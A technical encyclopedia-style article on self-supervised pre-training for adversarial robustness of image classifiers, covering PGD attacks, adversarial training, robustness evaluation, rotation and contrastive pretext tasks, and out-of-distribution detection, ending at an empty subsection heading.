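# Self-supervised pre-training for adversarial robustness

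## Adversarial attacks, self-supervised learning and the measurement of robustness

Self-supervised pre-training for adversarial robustness is a group of machine-learning methods that aim to make image models harder to fool by first training them on unlabelled images. Image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "horse" or "truck", can misclassify pictures that an attacker has slightly altered. The most reliable defence so far is to train the classifier on altered pictures with the correct labels, but this takes a lot of computation and works only partly. Since 2019, researchers have tried to gain some of the same resistance from an earlier stage of training, in which the network learns from a task whose answers come from the images themselves, such as restoring a hidden patch.

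### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it as an altered image x′ that is close to the original x under some distance metric and that the model assigns to a class other than the true one.

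The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), sets how close the altered image must stay to the original. It usually limits the change to each pixel value separately, which is called a bound on the ℓ∞ norm. Digital images store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most eight levels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with fixed budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of tiny photographs in ten and a hundred classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. The attacker on this leaderboard knows everything about the model, including its weights.

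To find an adversarial example, the attacker turns the training procedure around. Training adjusts the weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the model gives the correct label y a low probability. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. The attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) does this in one move, shifting every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

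$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here α is the step size, 𝒮 is the set of changes the budget permits, and Π moves any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range.

If a pixel has the value 100/255 and the budget is 8/255, the attack can move it anywhere from 92/255 to 108/255. PGD usually starts from a random point in that range, say 105/255. With a step size of 2/255, the first step takes the pixel to 107/255 if brightening it raises the loss. A second step in the same direction would reach 109/255, over the limit, so the projection sets it to 108/255. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step takes it down to 106/255. PGD updates all pixels this way at once, using only the sign of each pixel's gradient.

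### Why ordinary classifiers fail

A model's clean accuracy is its accuracy on unchanged test images. Its robust accuracy is, strictly, the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size, so papers report accuracy under a particular attack instead. This is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may fail to find an adversarial example that exists.

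A classifier trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 gets about 95% of clean images right and close to none of them after PGD at 8/255. Newer and larger networks have the same weakness. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, attacked ConvNeXt-L, a network with almost 200 million weights, on ten ImageNet classes where its clean accuracy was 100%. The one-step attack only brought it down to 89.4%, but PGD brought it down to 8.4%. (Their budget was 0.1, about three times 8/255, so this was a harsh test.)

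Small perturbations can change a model's prediction partly because ordinary training lowers the loss at the training images without explicitly constraining it at nearby points. The other reason is that an image has many pixels, so small changes to each can add up. Suppose a model computed a class score as a weighted sum of its inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If every weight had a magnitude of 0.1, an attacker who changed each value by 8/255 in the worst direction would shift the score by about 9.6. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, and would typically shift it by less than 0.2.

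*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that real networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, which lets small changes to the input add up. Taken literally, this account is wrong. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. But small changes can add up without exact linearity, so the account is still a reasonable first picture of what goes wrong.

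### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training is training on adversarial examples generated afresh at each step. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts. For a training set of n labelled images it comes to this:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

The inner part looks for the permitted change δ that most increases the loss on a given image. The outer part chooses weights that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the n images. In practice, PGD approximates the inner part, and ordinary training handles the outer one. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with seven PGD steps of size 2/255 and a budget of 8/255 had 45.8% robust accuracy when tested with twenty steps. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same network with standard training.

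That loss of clean accuracy is typical. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The mean gap in clean accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets was 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.52 on ImageNet and 17.47 on CIFAR-100. About half the comparisons used a similar architecture; with exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 13.96 points and the other two barely change.

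Mądry and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy geometrically. An ordinary classifier has to draw a boundary between points, while a robust one has to draw a more complicated boundary between small boxes around those points. A network without enough capacity to learn that boundary loses accuracy on normal images when trained to be robust. Their smallest networks predicted one class for every input.

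The extra computation in adversarial training comes from the inner loop, where each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. According to *Fast is better than free* (2020), training with N steps of PGD requires N times as many gradient computations as standard training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation for a training iteration with ten steps at nine times that of a regular one. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) introduced a shortcut that repeats each batch of images several times in a row and uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation.

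More training data and compute improve robustness, but slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 300 million synthetic training images. They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy on attacked images levels off near 90%, because the attack changes about one image in ten so much that the original label no longer fits. Perfect accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 is therefore not a sensible target.

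### How a defence can look stronger than it is

Robust accuracy is only as trustworthy as the attack behind it. Gradient masking is the case where a defence looks strong because attacks cannot find useful gradients, although adversarial examples still exist. It can arise from nothing more than scale. A classifier produces a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities p. The gradient of the usual loss is then

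$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Multiplying all the scores by a large constant doesn't change the model's decision on any image. But on an image the model classifies correctly, p for the right class goes to 1 and the other probabilities go to 0. The gradient then rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction in which to change the image.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. An improved version of PGD that used the usual loss left the model at 79.67%, hardly below its clean accuracy of 81.30%. A more varied set of attacks cut it to 40.22%. (Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43.17%, so they had not been taken in.)

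Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six completely and one partly, while PGD-based adversarial training held up. They also list warning signs of masking, such as one-step attacks beating multi-step attacks, attacks that ignore gradients beating attacks that use them, and attacks with an unlimited perturbation budget failing to reduce a model's accuracy to zero. Checking for these signs takes little effort, but people still skip it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-tested a recent defence and showed that two existing checks would have exposed its masking.

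Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One of these uses a loss whose gradients do not vanish when the model's scores are rescaled. The third attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

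AutoAttack, a set of attacks, was tested on 49 published models without random components, and robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one. For 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. One defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, and another from 31.4% to zero. These results made it easy to argue for a common test. RobustBench adopted AutoAttack, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the benchmark's standard tool.

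Croce and Hein called AutoAttack a minimal test, and that seems right, since the second entry on the RobustBench leaderboard scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design. The leaderboard also excludes models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop when they classify, because no standard attack is dependable against them. This rules out some defences that clean an image before classifying it.

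Even when two papers report robust accuracy correctly, their figures are comparable only if the dataset, architecture, perturbation budget and attack all match. Croce and Hein tested a classifier that Grathwohl and colleagues had also trained to model the images themselves, and its robust accuracy was 42.55% at a budget of 4/255 but only 6.36% at 8/255. Another training method in their tests scored 54.92% on CIFAR-10 and 28.42% on CIFAR-100. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a 40-step PGD attack tends to give figures about one point higher than AutoAttack on adversarially trained models, and on a model with masked gradients the difference can be tens of points. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images and a reduced set of attacks, and its figures were about 0.5% above the leaderboard's, so a gain of half a point between two papers is weak evidence of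 better robustness.

### Learning from images without labels

Self-supervised pre-training splits the training of a classifier into two stages. In the first, a network trains on a pretext task, whose answers come from the data and not from human labels. The second stage keeps only the encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into a vector of numbers called features. This stage attaches a classifier to the encoder and trains it on labelled images.

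That second stage can be run in two main ways. Linear probing freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier on top of it, so the result depends heavily on the pre-trained features. Full fine-tuning also trains all the encoder's weights on the labelled task, which can overwrite much of what the encoder learned in pre-training. Either method can use clean or adversarial images.

Pre-training can also be standard or adversarial. Standard pre-training uses unchanged images. Adversarial pre-training keeps the min-max form above but replaces the classification loss with the pretext loss. PGD then perturbs each image to make the pretext task harder, and the objective does not use class labels.

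The number of combinations grows quickly, and Qi and Shah (2022) complain in their review, *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, that this makes methods hard to compare. In the results they collect, RoCL, an early adversarial pre-training method, has 40.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the linear classifier is trained on clean images and 47.69% when it is trained on adversarial ones.

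Pretext tasks come in three broad families:

- Contrastive learning makes two altered views of one image, for instance by cropping and recolouring, and trains the encoder to give them similar features. In its usual form it also pushes apart the features of different images.
- Masked and denoising methods damage an image, by hiding patches or adding noise, and train the network to restore it. Qi and Shah report that masked pre-training does best with full fine-tuning, whereas contrastive features do better under linear probing.
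- Generative methods train a model of what natural images look like, good enough to produce new ones; diffusion models are the main current example. Such a model can clean an attacked image before a classifier sees it, or supply extra training images.

Robust pre-training is appealing in practice because many users can share one encoder, so making it robust once might protect all of them. However, they also share any weakness in it. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) points to recent attacks that target a public encoder directly and work regardless of the task users later train it for.

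A pretext task does not obviously favour robustness. In Qi and Shah's table, the contrastive method SimCLR reaches 91.25% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 under linear probing, but only 0.63% robust accuracy. Adversarial pre-training does far better, but it trains the encoder to resist changes that disrupt the pretext task, which may differ from the changes an attacker would use to make the finished classifier mislabel an image. Researchers have proposed that the benefit carries over through richer features, invariance to small changes, practice at removing noise, or a learned model of natural images. They disagree about whether a task without labels can supply robustness at all and, if it can, by which of these routes.

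## Out-of-distribution detection and the first case for self-supervision

An early argument for self-supervision was that a pretext task makes a network learn more about its images than classification requires. A network that sorts photographs into ten classes needs only the features that separate those classes. If one class is zebras, stripes may be enough, but the network needs other features to tell whether the zebra is upside down. On this view, the benefit doesn't show up in clean accuracy, because ordinary test images resemble the training images and features like stripes work on them. The extra knowledge matters only when someone attacks the image, adds noise to it or supplies a picture of something outside the training classes.

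The first evidence came from pre-training with labels. In 2018, Kaiming He and colleagues had found that pre-training on ImageNet made later training faster but not more accurate, as long as the network without pre-training was trained for long enough. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) accepted this for clean accuracy but measured robustness. They shrank ImageNet's photographs to CIFAR size, adversarially trained a classifier on them, and then adversarially fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for five epochs. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 was 57.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training from scratch. Clean accuracy was nearly equal, at 87.1% and 87.3% respectively. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 24.3% to 33.5%, again with almost no change in clean accuracy.

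Much of this robustness was already in the pre-trained encoder. Adversarially tuning only the last layer gave 46.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than adversarially training a whole network from scratch. The robustness also didn't depend much on ImageNet containing the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10, since removing 153 related classes lowered a smaller network's robust accuracy by only 1.04 points. The headline figure fell to 52.9% when Marius Mosbach, an outside evaluator, ran a stronger attack on 1,000 test images, using 100-step PGD from 1,000 random starting points.

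So robust features can transfer from one dataset to another. But the result gives weaker support to the idea that richer features are enough, because pre-training gave little robustness when it used no attacks or only attacks aimed at a particular wrong class. The pre-training also used more than a million labelled images.

### Adding a rotation task to adversarial training

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, looked for a similar gain with no additional images or labels. Their pretext task is rotation prediction: turn an image by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and train the network to predict which. In the adversarial experiments they ran it alongside the classification task and not as a separate first stage (*Adversarial Robustness* (2020) later compared the two arrangements). The network has a second output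 layer, or head, for the rotation, and both heads read the same features. For an attacked image x′ with label y, the training loss is

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x') \;+\; \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r} -\log p_{\mathrm{rot}}\left(r \mid R_r(x')\right)$$

Here R_r rotates the image by r degrees, p_rot is the probability that the second head assigns to the correct rotation, and λ is 0.5. During training, PGD perturbs the image to raise both parts of the loss. At test time, it attacks only the classifier.

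On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone gave 44.8% robust accuracy at 8/255, and adding the rotation loss raised this to 50.4%. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2% to 83.5%. The robust figures were the same with 20 and 100 attack steps, and a gradient-free attack gave no sign of gradient masking. These tests predate the stronger AutoAttack, so 50.4% is probably somewhat high. But the baseline faced the same PGD attack, so the 5.6-point difference is more believable than either figure.

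Rotation prediction helped much less when added to a better baseline. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises a model for changing its predictions between an image and its attacked version. Adding rotation prediction to it improved robust accuracy by only 1.22 points. The combination was 7.79 points better than plain adversarial training, so TRADES alone added about 6.6 points, compared with 5.6 for rotation prediction alone. Most of the two gains overlap, so a change to the loss on labelled images can provide much of the benefit of rotation prediction.

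### Does the gain come from learning shape?

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that predicting rotation may require a model of shape. A zebra's texture may identify it as a zebra but doesn't show whether it is upside down. The implied link to robustness is presumably that a perturbation of a few brightness levels can disturb fine texture but can't change the animal's shape. They don't test whether their network relies on shape.

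One of their controls shows that the prediction task matters. They trained networks without adversarial examples and tested them on images with fog, blur, noise and similar damage. Average accuracy was 72.3% with ordinary training and 76.9% with rotation prediction. Adding rotated images to the training set without training the network to predict the rotation lowered accuracy to 63.7%. This fits the shape explanation, but also any other in which the extra task improves the features.

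Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021), in *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, found that rotation has no special role. Training the network to solve a jigsaw puzzle, in which it must recognise how the tiles of an image have been shuffled, helped about as much. That isn't fatal to the shape explanation, since a jigsaw also depends on where the parts of an object go. Their other result is more awkward for it. At 8/255, adversarial training alone gave 44.69% on CIFAR-10, and the effect of rotation prediction depended on how they attacked the rotated copies during training:

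| How the rotated copies enter training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation task | 85.46% | 44.69% |
| Unattacked | 86.59% | 44.51% |
| Attacked through the classification loss | 86.24% | 45.77% |
| Attacked through both losses | 84.61% | 48.11% |

Learning to predict rotation does not seem to be enough, because the second row shows no clear gain in robustness. Kucer and colleagues instead attribute the improvement in the last row to a more varied set of attacks. The rotation paper, by contrast, reports that attacking only the classification branch worked about as well as attacking both, and attributes the improvement to the rotation loss itself. The studies used different networks, and Kucer and colleagues used one random rotation per image where the earlier study used all four. Either difference might matter, so the disagreement is unresolved.

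A more direct test of whether a network relies on shape uses pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) found that most self-supervised models classified such pictures by texture, as supervised ones do. SimCLR, a contrastive method, chose texture somewhat less often, in 58.3–61.2% of cases, but the supervised network Inception-V3 was on par at 60.7%. Training without labels evidently isn't enough to make a network prefer shape, though an adversarially trained network that also predicts rotations could still rely on it.

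Another possible explanation is that self-supervision reduces overfitting, which is severe in adversarial training. In the pre-training paper, Hendrycks and colleagues note that wide networks reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images but only 45.8% on attacked test images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that adding self-supervision reduces this overfitting and leads to flatter minima, meaning that the loss on attacked images changes less when the network's weights change slightly. The same pattern holds for TRADES, weight decay and even deliberate label noise, none of which has an obvious connection with shape.

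Stutz and colleagues show a correlation, so flatness may accompany the improvement without causing it. Still, reduced overfitting seems the better of the two explanations. It would explain why a jigsaw works as well as rotations and why rotations add so little to TRADES. The rotation paper describes self-supervision as strong regularization, a constraint on training that limits overfitting.

### Detecting images unlike the training data

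The other half of the 2019 case concerns out-of-distribution detection, which means identifying inputs unlike the training data. A classifier trained only on horses and trucks can separate them by the presence of wheels, but to detect that a bus is neither, it must have learned what trucks look like. Outliers close to the training data, such as the bus, are therefore hard to detect and seem to require a fuller model of ordinary inputs. Pretext tasks should improve detection if they provide such a model.

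A detector gives each image an anomaly score. The usual measure of its quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary image. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. An AUROC near zero means the detector ranks almost every pair in the wrong order.

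For a CIFAR-10 classifier with a rotation head, Hendrycks and colleagues combine two signals, which give the score

$$A(x) = -\,\mathrm{KL}\left[U \,\|\, p(y \mid x)\right] \;+\; \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r} -\log p_{\mathrm{rot}}\left(r \mid R_r(x)\right)$$

The KL term measures how far the predicted class probabilities are from U, the uniform distribution over the ten classes, so it is large when the classifier is confident. The paper prints this term with a plus sign, but it needs a minus sign for higher scores to indicate more unusual images. The second term is large when the network predicts the image's rotation poorly.

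For a typical photograph of a horse, the classifier might give "horse" a probability of 0.991 and each other class 0.001, which makes the KL term 3.9. If the rotation head gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 at every angle, its loss is 0.05, and the anomaly score is 0.05 − 3.9, or about −3.9. For a close-up of gravel, the classifier might give "frog" 0.55 and every other class 0.05, for a KL term of 0.5. Gravel looks much the same at every rotation, so the rotation head gives each angle 0.25, for a loss of 1.4. The score is 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, far above the horse's.

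The rotation term is useful when the classifier is confidently wrong. If the classifier labelled the gravel a frog with the same confidence that it labelled the horse a horse, the KL terms would be identical, but the gravel would still score −2.5 against the horse's −3.9.

Across eight kinds of outlier, this score raised the average AUROC from 91.4%, for a detector that uses only the classifier's highest class probability, to 96.2%. AUROC rose from 87.9% to 97.4% for close-ups of textures, but less for CIFAR-100 images, the nearest outliers in the test, where it went from 87.2% to 90.9%. At a threshold that catches 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, the detector still wrongly flags 44.9% of ordinary images, compared with 45.9% before. The contrast is sharper in the pre-training paper, where the average AUROC for a CIFAR-100 model rose from 69.4% to 83.1%, mostly because of gains on two kinds of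 random noise. With CIFAR-10 images as the outliers, there was no gain (75.5% before and 75.3% after).

The one-class test gives better support. The network trains on a single CIFAR-10 class, and the other nine classes are the outliers. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues explain in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) that ordinary classification fails with one class because a network can reach a perfect training score by giving every input the same label. A transformation task avoids this by supplying several labels. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the network to predict rotations together with horizontal and vertical shifts of up to eight pixels, and they treated an image as an outlier if the network gave low probabilities to the correct transformations.

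The self-supervised detector had a mean AUROC of 90.1%, compared with 87.3% for a supervised detector trained on a large, varied set of outlier images. It did better on eight of the ten classes but clearly worse on airplanes (77.5% against 87.6%), perhaps because a photographed airplane has no reliable right way up. Using the outlier images as well raised its mean to 95.6%. The choice of pretext task evidently matters a great deal, since other self-supervised methods did badly in the same test. Deep InfoMax, which trains features to retain as much information about the image as possible, scored 57.9%, slightly worse than a classical method working on raw pixels.

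On 30 ImageNet classes, again training on one class at a time, the gap was much wider, with the self-supervised detector scoring 85.7% and the supervised one 56.1%. Part of this gap comes from the architecture. Adding self-attention, which helps a network compare distant regions of an image, raised the plain rotation detector from 65.3% to 81.6%, and the paper lists no supervised detector with self-attention. But much of the gap also comes from the pretext task, since rotations and shifts together reached 77.9% without self-attention.

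### Do good detectors resist attack?

The rotation paper doesn't show that a network that is better at detecting out-of-distribution images is also more robust to adversarial attacks. It used adversarial training for its robust classifiers but not for its detectors, and it didn't test the detectors against attacks. It also doesn't report how a network trained with rotation prediction but without adversarial training performs under PGD.

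An attacker can fool a detector by following the gradient of its anomaly score, raising the score for ordinary images or lowering it for outliers. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) found that leading detectors could fail catastrophically under either kind of attack. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) attacked detectors built on large pre-trained models, changing only the outliers and by at most 1/255. One detector used a vision transformer pre-trained with labels, and another used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

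Purely self-supervised detectors do no better. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) uses contrastive learning but treats strongly altered copies of an image as different images, so it trains on near outliers. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) attacked CSI in the one-class CIFAR-10 test. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) attacked a detector of manufacturing defects built on DINOv2, a widely used encoder trained on unlabeled images. This detector stores the features of small patches from a few pictures of flawless products and scores a new picture by how far its most unusual patches lie from the nearest stored ones.

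| Detector | Attack budget | AUROC before attack | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (Fort) | 1/255 | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| CLIP (Fort) | 1/255 | 94.68% | below 10% |
| CSI (Mirzaei and colleagues) | 8/255 | 94.3% | 2.7% |
| DINOv2, four reference pictures (Khan and Krawczyk) | 8/255 | 97.5% | 25.8% |

The rows use different datasets and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the detectors, but in each one a detector with an excellent score on clean images does worse than guessing under attack. The DINOv2 detector might do even worse under a more exact attack. The distance to the nearest stored patch doesn't give a steady gradient, so Khan and Krawczyk attacked through a small network trained to predict that distance. They also built a defence that shifts the image by a few pixels and maps disturbed features back towards clean ones, which raised the AUROC to 76.2%,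 or 67.1% against an attacker who takes the defence into account.

Some results seem more favorable to self-supervision. *CADet* (2022) presents a contrastive detector that is good at flagging adversarial images, because the perturbation makes it harder for the encoder to match different views of the same picture. But those attacks target classification, and an attacker who knows about the detector can also target its score. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated images, and its strongest attacks succeeded at most 62% of the time against the one based on DINOv2. The paper attributes this to the stability of self-supervised features. That may be right, but the paper also mentions an aspect of DINOv2's architecture that could contribute, and a detector that fails this often is not robust in practice.

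Combining self-supervision with adversarial training, as the rotation paper does for classification, does not guarantee robust detection either. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, re-tested a defence called OSAD, which adds a self-supervised loss and a denoising loss to adversarial training on ordinary images. Its designers had attacked the classifier and not the detector, which is a weak test because a perturbation that changes the predicted class need not push the anomaly score in the wrong direction. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the scores directly at 8/255, OSAD's scores shifted drastically, and almost all the earlier methods in their tests fell below chance. They argue that training must include attacked outliers too, because training on attacked ordinary images alone gives no reason to expect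 robustness on other inputs.

Mirzaei and colleagues propose a detector that follows this advice without using a pretext task. They generate outliers by altering ordinary images just enough to change what they depict, then adversarially train a classifier to distinguish the outliers from ordinary images. In the one-class CIFAR-10 test, the detector's AUROC is 87.4% on clean images, below CSI's 94.3%, but it is still 70.2% under attack. When they replaced the generated outliers with random noise, the AUROC under attack fell to 15.2%.

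## Contrastive pre-training against adversarial examples

Contrastive learning teaches a network to ignore small changes to an image more directly than rotation prediction does, because it already trains the encoder to ignore changes in cropping and colour. Perhaps researchers can simply add adversarial perturbations to the changes the encoder learns to ignore, which is the invariance view of how self-supervision could provide robustness.

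Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, argue that models are fragile partly because a small change to the input can cause a large change in the features. Preventing this would protect any linear classifier built on the encoder. Such a classifier gives class y the score w_y · z, where z is the vector of features. If an attack moves the features by Δz, the lead of class y over another class j changes by at most

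$$|(w_y - w_j)\cdot\Delta z| \;\le\; \|w_y - w_j\|\,\|\Delta z\|$$

Suppose class y leads class j by 2 and ‖w_y − w_j‖ is 4. Then the attack must move the features by at least 0.5 to overturn the lead. This works even if whoever trains the encoder doesn't know the classes.

The pretext task must also keep the features of different images apart, because an encoder that gave every image the same features would be perfectly invariant but useless.

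### The InfoNCE loss and an attack without labels

Contrastive methods usually do both jobs with a loss called InfoNCE, or NT-Xent in SimCLR's version. Let z be the features of one view, z⁺ the features of another view of the same image (the positive), and z₁⁻, z₂⁻ and so on the features of other images (the negatives). The loss is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau} + \sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z_k^-)/\tau}}$$

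Here sim is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, and the temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The fraction acts as the probability that the encoder matches a view to its true partner. Lowering the loss draws partners together and spreads different images apart, effects researchers call alignment and uniformity.

Take a temperature of 0.5, a positive with similarity 0.9, and two negatives with similarities 0.1 and −0.2. Dividing by the temperature gives 1.8, 0.2 and −0.4, so the loss is

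$$-\log\frac{e^{1.8}}{e^{1.8}+e^{0.2}+e^{-0.4}} = -\log\frac{6.05}{6.05+1.22+0.67} \approx 0.27$$

Now suppose an attack pushes the similarity of the positive down to 0.2 and leaves the negatives alone:

$$-\log\frac{e^{0.4}}{e^{0.4}+e^{0.2}+e^{-0.4}} = -\log\frac{1.49}{1.49+1.22+0.67} \approx 0.82$$

The probability of the correct match has fallen from 76% to 44%. Random guessing among three candidates would give 33%. The attack can do more damage by also making the image resemble a negative. If the similarity to the first negative rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss reaches about 1.19.

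PGD can generate adversarial examples for contrastive pre-training without labels, because it needs only a loss that is differentiable with respect to the pixels, such as InfoNCE. The attacker makes the model match a view to the wrong image, whereas in supervised training the attacker makes it choose the wrong class. The correct match is known because the training program made both views from the same image.

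*Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) describes attacks that don't need the contrastive loss. They push an image's features away from their original position or towards those of a chosen target. An attacker with access only to a public encoder can give a photograph of a cat the features of a dog, and so fool a private classifier that uses the encoder. Petrov and Kwiatkowska halved the success rate of this kind of impersonation by training MoCo v2, a contrastive encoder, on label-free attacks.

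### RoCL: the attacked image as another view

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, turned the label-free attack into a training method called RoCL, for robust contrastive learning. Each training step works like this:

1. Crop and recolour an image at random, twice, to make two views.
2. Run PGD on one view to raise its contrastive loss, with the other view as the positive and other images as the negatives.
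3. Update the encoder so that the clean view has features similar to those of both the other view and the attacked copy. An extra term in the loss matches the attacked copy directly with the other view.

Under linear probing, RoCL reached 40.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, not far below the 44.50% that supervised adversarial training reached with the same ResNet-18 architecture. RoCL's clean accuracy was slightly higher, at 83.71% compared with 81.63%.

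RoCL also did well against some attacks that weren't used in its training. One of these limits the total change to an image rather than the change to each pixel. Under the larger of two limits, RoCL's accuracy was 76.17%, compared with 55.74% for supervised adversarial training. The invariance view would lead us to expect this, because label-free training doesn't specifically target the perturbations that cross one set of class boundaries.

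But these figures were measured with PGD, which seems a poor guide to RoCL's robustness. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, measured RoCL at 39.54% under PGD and 28.38% under AutoAttack. The supervised encoder in the same test lost only about two points, from 44.40% to 42.22%. More PGD steps would not have revealed the problem, because Kim and colleagues still measured RoCL at 39.74% after 100 steps.

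The choice of training attack also affects robustness. Kim and colleagues tried four measures of how far the attack had moved an image from its partner. Robust accuracy was 40.27% with the contrastive loss and 40.12% with squared distance, but 21.05% with the sum of absolute differences and 9.30% with cosine similarity. All four attacks disturb the features, so invariance alone doesn't explain these differences.

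### ACL: clean and attacked pairs

Jiang and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time, called ACL (adversarial contrastive learning). They compared three ways of putting attacked images into SimCLR:

- Adversarial-to-adversarial attacks both views and trains the encoder to match them.
- Adversarial-to-standard attacks one view and matches it with the clean version of the other.
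- Dual stream computes one contrastive loss on the clean pair and another on the attacked pair, then adds the two with equal weight.

They then fine-tuned the whole ResNet-18 on labelled, attacked images with the TRADES loss. Their comparison on CIFAR-10 also includes Selfie, an earlier pretext task in which the network identifies the missing patches of an image. The robust accuracies were measured under PGD attacks at 8/255.

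| Pre-training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 79.90% | 49.36% |
| Selfie | 80.05% | 49.83% |
| SimCLR, no attacks | 81.57% | 49.97% |
| Adversarial-to-adversarial | 78.68% | 50.12% |
| Adversarial-to-standard | 80.82% | 52.11% |
| Dual stream | 82.19% | 52.82% |

SimCLR adds little robustness, so training an encoder to be invariant to crops and colour changes doesn't by itself make it invariant to attacks. Matching only attacked pairs also adds little robustness, and it lowers clean accuracy below that of a network with no pre-training. Jiang and colleagues think that training only for worst-case consistency degrades the features. The dual stream avoids this by keeping the ordinary contrastive task. Later papers call this version ACL.

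The gain was larger on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy rose from 23.07% to 28.33%, and smaller with a much larger network on CIFAR-10 (55.46% to 56.72%). Pre-training also sped up later training. The pre-trained ResNet-18 reached 47.38% robust accuracy after one epoch of fine-tuning, while the randomly initialised one needed 74 more epochs to reach the same accuracy.

#### Separate batch-normalisation statistics

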